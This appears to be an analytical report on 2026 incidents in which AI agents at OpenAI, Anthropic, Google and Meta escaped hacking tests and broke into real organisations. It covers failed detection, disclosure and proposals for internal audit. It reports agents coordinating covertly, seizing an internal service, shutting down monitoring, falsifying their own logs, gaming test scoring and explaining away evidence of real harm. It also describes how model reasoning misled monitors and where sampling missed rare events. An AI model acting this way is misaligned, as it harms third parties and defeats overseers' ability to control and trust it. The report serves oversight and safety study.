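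| 4–5 July | Agents' heavy activity knocks out an internal service, and monitoring raises another alert | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service, shut it down and rebuild it | Understanding |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses have been fixed | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Action |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI knows | Noticing |
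| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data | Understanding |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | Action, which comes after the harm |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matches | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and discloses its role publicly the next day | None, but the harm is done |

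### Three chances before the intrusion

Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet, though only one team there knew. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its findings, OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the July incident did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI does not say whom the team told in May, or whether the team thought the matter was serious.

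The May observation was perhaps the most valuable of the three, because OpenAI was still training the model that later did most of the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* cites OpenAI's finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Someone who had understood the problem in May could have corrected the training, whereas by July staff could only try to contain a model that had already learned this behavior.

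The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff then advised that the test could continue. They may have found the suspicious network activity less alarming because it came from a hacking test. Staff at Société Générale similarly dismissed alerts about Jérôme Kerviel because they expected recording errors on a busy desk.

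But besides noisy hacking, the responders had seen agents leaving messages for one another and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, although the test was supposed to isolate them. So at least two groups of employees had seen the agents' messages before July, and neither group's findings reached the leaders in charge on 5 July. OpenAI's summary mentions only the team in May.

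The response on 5 July was quick and, as ordinary security work, competent. Responders took the service offline the same day, removed the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The next day OpenAI told the software's supplier about a flaw. These steps did not address the models' tendency to look for ways around restrictions, though they might have been enough if a human intruder had caused the outage.

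OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again early on 8 July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or whether anyone responsible for the models' behaviour took part in the decision. Unlike UBS's main repair before Kweku Adoboli's largest losses, OpenAI's repairs closed the weaknesses its staff knew about, but the agents found others.

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had broken out of test environments before and that "we always try to patch them". The employee added that nobody could patch everything a creative AI can do. The article also relays a Reuters report that staff had earlier found an agent's notes on getting around internal restrictions, and that models had shut down monitoring systems during previous tests. If these accounts are right, such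 incidents were frequent enough to seem routine, which helps explain why nobody treated the one in June as an emergency.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes only that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The May observation probably seemed less important at the time than it does now. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service without permission.

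### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and published a notice on 16 July that blamed an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI first asked whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. An employee who knew about the events of May, June and early July might have asked instead whether the agents were OpenAI's own.

OpenAI says it sent Hugging Face an enquiry as a customer on 17 July, but The Decoder, citing Reuters and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, says the companies did not communicate until around 20 July. Both accounts can be true if the enquiry was routine and Wolf meant the first conversation about OpenAI's involvement.

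The alert of 19 July came from a security tool that flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems, which its agents were by then attacking. It did not concern Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server, so they might have identified OpenAI without its help. But OpenAI might not have discovered its own role so soon if the agents had stopped after 13 July.

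Stopping the models took longer than finding them. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. This suggests that OpenAI lacked a complete list of where its riskiest models were running, which responders would need to stop them quickly.

### What employees had told executives

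*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next, reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the intrusion because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

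A spokesman for OpenAI replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The employees are anonymous, and The New York Times, which saw the messages, is suing OpenAI over copyright. But its article describes a specific warning about the gap that mattered in July. If the article is accurate, this warning went further than the observations of May and June because it reached people who could have paid for more monitoring, but they prioritized the release schedule. Managers at Barings likewise left Nick Leeson's powers in place after reading an accurate audit report about them.

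The article also describes how OpenAI handled outside warnings. In July, the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a non-profit reported another flaw through the official reporting programme, where the report languished until one of the non-profit's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised. But a reporting channel is unreliable if a serious warning gets a faster response through a personal contact.

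### Why nobody was watching these tests

OpenAI already had a system, called chain-of-thought monitoring, that might have caught the agents. It automatically reads the reasoning a model writes while it works, along with its actions, and flags signs of misconduct. OpenAI had used it mainly on models that helped its own staff write software, and much less on research work such as training and testing. Tests ran on a separate system without monitoring by default, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder. Employees also struggled to keep up with the data from many tests running at once.

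OpenAI had good reason to switch off some safeguards. It wanted to test the full extent of a model's abilities, and a filter that blocks hacking would make a capable model look harmless. Customers' versions also come with instructions to stay within bounds, and another model can review their riskier actions. OpenAI relied on the isolated test environment to make up for the missing safeguards.

That argument applies to safeguards that interfere with the model, but not to a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person, which need not change the test result. The models in these tests were the least monitored and also had the fewest restrictions. In its report, OpenAI gives no reason for leaving the tests unmonitored, except that earlier efforts had focused on coding. The computing power required may have been another factor, since OpenAI now plans to use significantly more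 of it for monitoring.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI's systems failed to alert the researchers running the test. The security tools that did raise alerts watched for unusual activity on networks and accounts but could not show what the agent was trying to do, so responders had to work that out. They would have learned much more from the agents' written reasoning, in which some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task.

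### Would monitoring have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because agents had been on the internet since early on 8 July and the breach began on 11 July. A monitor that caught the first unauthorised access would have given about three days' warning. OpenAI may have claimed only "more than a day" out of caution, or because the system would have missed the earliest signs.

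But the claim concerns the system as it stood in late August, when OpenAI already knew what to look for. OpenAI says it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at recognising the behaviour in this incident when it reviewed old records. If the system now in use shares those improvements, it has been adjusted to catch behaviour that OpenAI already knew about. How well it would catch a different kind of misconduct is harder to know.

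OpenAI also doesn't say how often the system raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test involves 50,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in every 1,000. Staff would receive 50 false alarms, and checking them at half an hour each would take 25 hours. If that happened with every large test, staff would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, much as JPMorgan raised risk limits that its traders kept breaching.

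Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. The two statements seem to conflict, unless they refer to different logs.

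An outsider could test OpenAI's claim by running the August system on the July transcripts. A fair test would also include ordinary work, to count false alarms, and incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve the system. The researchers from METR and Redwood had the July transcripts, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, in a separate exercise between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July but did not verify OpenAI's fixes. METR may get another chance, because ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it will assess OpenAI's monitoring under an agreement announced in November.

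### The new rules for responding

OpenAI promised several changes to how it handles alerts:

- It is developing severity triggers, a list of behaviours that staff must escalate and the response that each level of severity requires. The list will include attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.
- Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams on call cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
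- It will specify who has the right to make the main decisions, such as pausing a test, isolating a system, telling affected outsiders and approving a restart.
- It is building tools that let responders stop every test of a given type at once, and that end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of these because it changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the rule, a severe alert stops the test unless someone can show that the alert is wrong. Staff can no longer dismiss an alert with a plausible explanation, which was usually enough at Société Générale.

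On 19 July, the rule could have led OpenAI to pause the tests at 12:33 UTC, half an hour after the 12:03 alert. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in the company's own systems at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests only at 17:37. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI did not at first know how serious this one was. An official could have wrongly rated it as minor and left the agents running. UBS's internal audit made a similar mistake when it rated a serious fault as a medium risk.

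The right to approve a restart addresses the mistake of 7 July, and severity triggers might have brought the May observation to the right people. But much of this was still only planned in August. OpenAI's report lists the decisions that need an owner but doesn't name the owners. OpenAI says that its safety committees oversee the changes and that its review of how staff responded is continuing.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on models it meant to deploy. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Stopping ExploitGym in June to find out why the agents were exchanging messages would very probably have caused less disruption.

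According to DT Next, OpenAI disclosed in September that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of past activity also found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected. OpenAI reacted far more strongly than it had in early July. It paused training of its most advanced models and then decided not to release the newest, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Six days on site

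OpenAI brought in outside researchers while its own investigation was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they questioned how it had selected the data and noted that the data were incomplete.

The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These came from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the data covered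 the vast majority of relevant activity.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but the researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

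Nobody could have read all the material. The researchers reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes). If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them all, or about 65 years of full-time work.

The researchers therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The choice was awkward because agents running on the same model had taken part in the intrusion. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk as saying that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. The researchers also found falsified records that the model had missed. Their message count is fairly reliable because it comes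 from a stored copy of the message board. Findings that rest on the model's judgement, such as why agents joined the attack, deserve more caution.

### Objections to the inquiry's terms

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the models did and why. OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its investigation. The inquiry offers the best outside account of the agents' behaviour, but under these terms it could not establish what OpenAI's staff knew in May or why they let the test continue in June.

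METR had recently proposed a broader kind of inquiry. It called on AI companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones in depth, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover three topics from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

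Critics also objected to OpenAI's control over the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) judged the inquiry incomplete because the researchers' visits were short and they relied on AI analysis. It quotes Greenblatt's own complaint that the AI's output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledge the same limits in their report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, praised the researchers but argued that the inquiry was not truly independent, since their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

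The researchers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

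That admission is unusually frank, and it describes a mild form of the pressure that leads to capture. An outside investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to be tactful. But the alternative in July was probably no outside inquiry, and the researchers did publish embarrassing findings. Someone who could demand documents and question staff without OpenAI's consent could more easily find out who knew what before 11 July. The lawsuit California filed in November may eventually reveal some of those facts.

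## Anthropic, 2026: intrusions found months later by reviewing old tests

In late July 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, searched the records of old tests and found three intrusions by its models. The earliest of these dated from April. In August it found a fourth, from January. The organisations that the models broke into had raised no alarm, whereas Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

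All four happened during hacking tests, in which a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, and they ended up attacking real organisations.

### A search that took a day

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then began searching its own test records on 23 July, saw signs that models had reached the internet, and halted all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Of the 141,006 test runs it searched, six contained intrusions, four of them into the same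 organisation.

Anthropic therefore found in about a day what it had overlooked since April. The signals were already in its records, so the process failed at noticing, the second of the five steps. Anthropic had some reason to look sooner. In May, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from isolated environments. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was one of four developers that supplied information for it.

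The two organisations that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either, and might never have learned of them without the search.

### Why nobody noticed at the time

Anthropic wrote the models' instructions, and Irregular built the environment they worked in. In July Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, but also called it a misconfiguration that neither had known about. These explanations differ, because in a misunderstanding one side may have intended the connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* doesn't settle which is right. It describes the internet access as unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access, and promises clearer documentation of each test's setup.

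Whichever explanation is right, each company could assume that the other had made sure the environment was sealed. Someone could have tested the seal by trying to open an outside website from inside. Anthropic conceded that careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic would have had a second chance to catch the intrusions if it had read the test records promptly. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards.

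Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 1% of the 141,006 runs and recognises every intrusion in them. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the six bad runs is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

A 10% sample would raise the chance to about 47%. Anthropic doesn't say how large its samples were.

In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The effort concentrated on Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic said in an August post that the work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

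Irregular gives several reasons why these tests are hard to monitor. Ordinary security software raises an alert when it detects an attack, but in a hacking test the model is supposed to attack, so nearly everything looks suspicious. The intrusions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

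These are real difficulties, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes a security executive, Justin Elze, who thought Irregular should have solved them before selling its services. Traffic to the outside was also a useful signal that required little judgement, since a network that is supposed to be sealed should have none.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, caught a similar problem in days rather than months. It had deliberately allowed internet access in a hacking test that began on 25 July, and some models went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. According to OpenAI (2026), one of whose models was involved, the institute's monitoring didn't prevent this but detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

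### How the diagnosis changed

In its July statement, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is how far a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been misled about where they were. It was also encouraged that the newest model involved, an internal research model, stopped its attack after identifying its target as real.

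By 31 August Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

On 9 September Anthropic published an assessment that withdrew much of the July explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what they had written. Its researchers had since tested those beliefs by taking the information that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had received during its intrusion and showing it piece by piece to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of real systems. During the intrusion, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions.

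The researchers also reran the research model from the point where it had stopped its attack. It stopped again in only about 5.5% of the reruns, so the behaviour that had encouraged Anthropic in July was probably luck.

The revised diagnosis requires different repairs. If the only fault is an open connection, closing it solves the problem. But a model that explains away signs of real harm could also do damage in other settings where a safeguard fails. The July diagnosis also suited Anthropic, which sells these models, although the company published the less flattering one six weeks later. It says its July analysis was only preliminary because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a good reason to publish the facts within a week, but Anthropic could have waited to name a cause.

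Anthropic also admitted in September that its pre-release tests for bad behaviour had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs that the setting was simulated and signs that it was real. When it built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

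These percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the environment was simulated. Still, Anthropic missed the behaviour before release because nobody had thought of this exercise, since it could hardly have overlooked a result of 82%.

Anthropic had also seen a weaker warning sign before release. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the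 model's behaviour. The decision was defensible on the evidence available, but it shows how easily a developer can discount a small warning when doing so brings a clear commercial advantage.

### What a search of old records can establish

A retrospective search can find failures that nobody suspected at the time, so that a company can warn the victims and correct the cause before the next test. Other organisations have since used the method. By 31 August, METR (2026) had initially scanned its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

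But Anthropic's first search missed the January intrusion because it covered only the runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. Another set of runs also had access, which Anthropic had overlooked much as the original testers had overlooked the open connection. Anthropic found those runs and the intrusion in August, while it was assembling records for METR to examine. Involving an outside investigator therefore helped even before the investigation began.

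Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records from many kinds of testing and training. Software first selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of the search. A hypothetical search that misses 30% of intrusions would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic's staff also knew what the four looked like when they designed the search. They could learn more by planting made-up intrusions of different kinds in the records and counting how many the search finds.

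An AI model that reviews another can also be misled by the other model's reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, in which a Claude model reads records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning misled it into treating everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the OpenAI case, the agents' reasoning would have helped a monitor, so monitors may need to judge actions both with and without the reasoning.

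The wider search found the Mythos 5 incident, so the same argument did not prevent detection this time. Anthropic tested newer monitors that block actions as they happen, and reported that they reliably caught the behaviour. As with OpenAI's claim about its own improved monitoring, this result comes from testing against incidents the company already understood.

Even a complete search can't undo an intrusion or explain why a model behaved as it did. METR argues that investigators need to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find the cause. Anthropic did some of this in its experiments and agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, which later received employee-level access (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

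### One contractor, four developers

Irregular also ran tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website from the same environment. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had also broken into an outside company's service. Reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta had not confirmed this, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register. Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May.

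The four developers may have depended on a single control, even though each had its own security staff. All of them used the same contractor's environment, and none has said that it checked the isolation itself. Suppose, for illustration, that any one company testing the connection had a 50% chance of discovering the fault. Independent tests by all four developers would have had about a 94% chance of finding it (1 − 0.5⁴), while a single check by Irregular would have had a 50% chance, however many customers relied on it.

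A second mistake spread in the same way. Irregular normally checks that the fictional companies in its exercises don't share a name with a real one. It missed a match in one scenario, so models from several developers mistook the same real company for their target.

Each developer also saw only its own records, and nobody was looking at all the customers' records together. Intrusions were so rare that any one developer might have had very few to find.

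Sharing a contractor did help once Anthropic had found the problem, because Irregular could disable the faulty test and warn its other customers within days. If each developer had used a different contractor, a discovery at Anthropic would have revealed little about Google's tests. But Irregular gave the warning only after one customer had searched its records, and the intrusions had been going on for months.

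Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of rules. Before each evaluation, testers should confirm that the environment is sealed and that the exercise can be solved. They should also state clearly which systems are off limits and monitor the tests as they run. These rules address the faults Anthropic found, but they leave much of the checking to the testers, so a contractor could again be the only one checking its own work. Anthropic also promised to check its vendors more rigorously, which would add a second check if its own staff tested whether the environments were sealed.

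### What the companies volunteered

The companies differed in how readily they told the public.

| Developer | Date of the intrusions | How it learned of them | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Its own search, 24 July | Its own statement, 30 July |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Assembling records for METR, August | Its own assessment, 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Irregular told it, 29 July | Its own statement, 4 August |
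| Meta | Not stated | Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July | Meta's confirmation, early August |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular told it, late July | Google's confirmation, 18 September, after a newspaper asked |

Google did not tell the public about the intrusions for about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal made enquiries. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities. Google argued that it did not need to tell the public because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

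Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is better evidence than the single stop that encouraged Anthropic in July. But Anthropic's reruns show that a model can stop once and carry on in most other attempts, and outsiders could not check whether Gemini does the same because Google did not say which version was involved. Public disclosure is also useful even when no harm follows. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and a developer that used a different contractor would not have received Irregular's private warning.

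Irregular was less open than most of its customers. In early August it declined to say whether companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. It later said that it had already notified every affected developer by then. In its August post, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Irregular later said that Google's case involved the same problem as the others, so it is hard to see why Google was not a relevant customer.

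The August post also said that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because one evaluation scenario had caused them all. Anthropic's statement contradicts this, since its three July incidents each involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Irregular gave no total, so outsiders could not tell how many organisations its tests had affected.

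Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, in an incident unrelated to Irregular. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. OpenAI had by then published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, so a company's openness about one incident is weak evidence that it has disclosed the rest.

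## Internal audit and embedded evaluators at AI developers

Judging by their own accounts, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had anyone outside the testing teams who routinely checked that hacking tests were sealed off from the internet. Internal auditors or embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems or staff) could do this. Researchers have proposed internal audit for AI developers since at least 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026.

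### What the developers already have

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023, revised 2024) compared developers' public statements with good practice in other industries and found no sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. Schuett acknowledged that some of these might exist under other names or out of public view.

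The first of the three lines is clearly the researchers and engineers who train, test and release the models. Several groups did part of the second line's work. OpenAI's Preparedness team managed only catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, and the company had announced a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council worked mainly to uphold the company's ethics principles. Anthropic had a team that stress-tested its alignment methods, which resembles an auditor's work, but Schuett does not describe the team as independent of management.

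The boards also have some authority. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and the company's 2023 safety framework allowed the board to overrule senior management. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the company's safety framework, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could elect and remove some of the directors. In 2024 all three developers' frameworks included promises to pause development and release if safeguards were too weak for a model's abilities. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor.

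It is less clear who can stop work on an ordinary day. OpenAI promised only after the intrusion at Hugging Face to specify who may pause a test or approve a restart. It is also unclear who sets the pay of staff in the second-line groups, and whether those staff can reach the directors without going through the chief executive. At JPMorgan, part of the problem was that a risk officer reported to the head of the business he was checking.

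### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a head of internal audit tells it how far to trust those reports. As a warning, Schuett cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information. Altman returned and some of the directors resigned. Schuett admits that nobody can say what an auditor would have changed.

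Auditors could also examine the developer's evaluations, which Schuett thinks may mislead for four reasons. The developer may not test for some abilities. Results from a laboratory may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who test a model are often those who built it and want to release it. Most tests record only what a model does, so a model that behaved well only during tests could pass them. Anthropic had the first problem with Claude Mythos 5. An auditor could have asked how the company chose its tests, but might not have thought of the test that later exposed the model's misbehaviour.

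A developer's safety framework needs checking because a pause is very expensive, which gives the people who decide whether safeguards are adequate a strong incentive to say they are. Auditors could attend their meetings, interview them and read the documents behind the decision.

Employees could also take their worries to the auditors. According to The New York Times, two OpenAI employees sent executives a warning about monitoring before the July intrusion. An internal auditor could have taken that warning to the board.

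Schuett concedes that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The bank cases show how serious the last two problems are. Barings' auditors dropped their most useful test after Nick Leeson objected to it, and UBS's auditors found a serious fault but rated it a medium risk. Finding capable auditors may be the hardest problem for AI developers to solve, because few people can tell whether an alignment test is sound, and developers want to hire those people to build and test models.

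Schuett also cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though the link may exist because companies that take controls seriously are more willing to pay for auditors. He concludes that internal audit may not be enough, but that developers should not skip such an obvious first step.

### Choosing what to audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices and distinguishes three levels at which auditors could work.

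| Level | Example of what auditors check | How fast the result goes out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can delay a release or override a control | Slowest | Low | Low |

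Model audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but they go out of date quickly. Gomez and her colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. Audits of systems and governance stay valid longer and cost less. The events of 2026 suggest that developers need audits at all three levels. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests was a system fault, OpenAI's decision to restart testing on 7 July was a governance matter, and the propensity to attack real companies was a property of the models.

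A company can staff internal audit with its own employees or hire an outside firm. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company, but an outside firm may be more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff brings in outside specialists. The company could then give people different levels of access. Some would see only policies and organisation charts, while others would interview staff or examine code, logs and test results.

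They also recommend different schedules for different subjects, from annual reviews to continuous automated checks. More frequent audits stay relevant but take more of the developers' time.

### One control from start to finish

An audit of the seal on hacking tests could go as follows. The company and all the figures are invented.

1. The auditors find the rule. Before each test, somebody outside the testing team must confirm that the environment has no route to the internet. If a model makes an outside connection anyway, staff must stop the test within 30 minutes.
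2. They make their own list of tests. The testing team lists 400 for the quarter, but the company's computing records show 430, so the auditors ask about the other 30.
3. They choose 60 tests at random and look for the confirmations. They find 51. In the other nine cases, the contractor that built the environment had confirmed its own work.
4. They repeat the check themselves, trying to open an outside web page from inside 60 environments. Two of the pages load.
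5. They test the alarm by making a harmless outside connection. The alarm sounds after four minutes, but the test runs for three hours because the engineer on call doesn't know whether she may stop it.
6. They report the faults to a board committee, with a severity rating, a named manager responsible for each repair and a deadline.
7. After the deadline, they repeat steps 4 and 5.

Most of these steps belong to a system audit, but step 5 also reveals a governance problem. Step 2 guards against overlooking test runs, as Anthropic did when it first searched its records. Step 7 guards against repairs that look sound in documents but don't work in practice, as happened at UBS.

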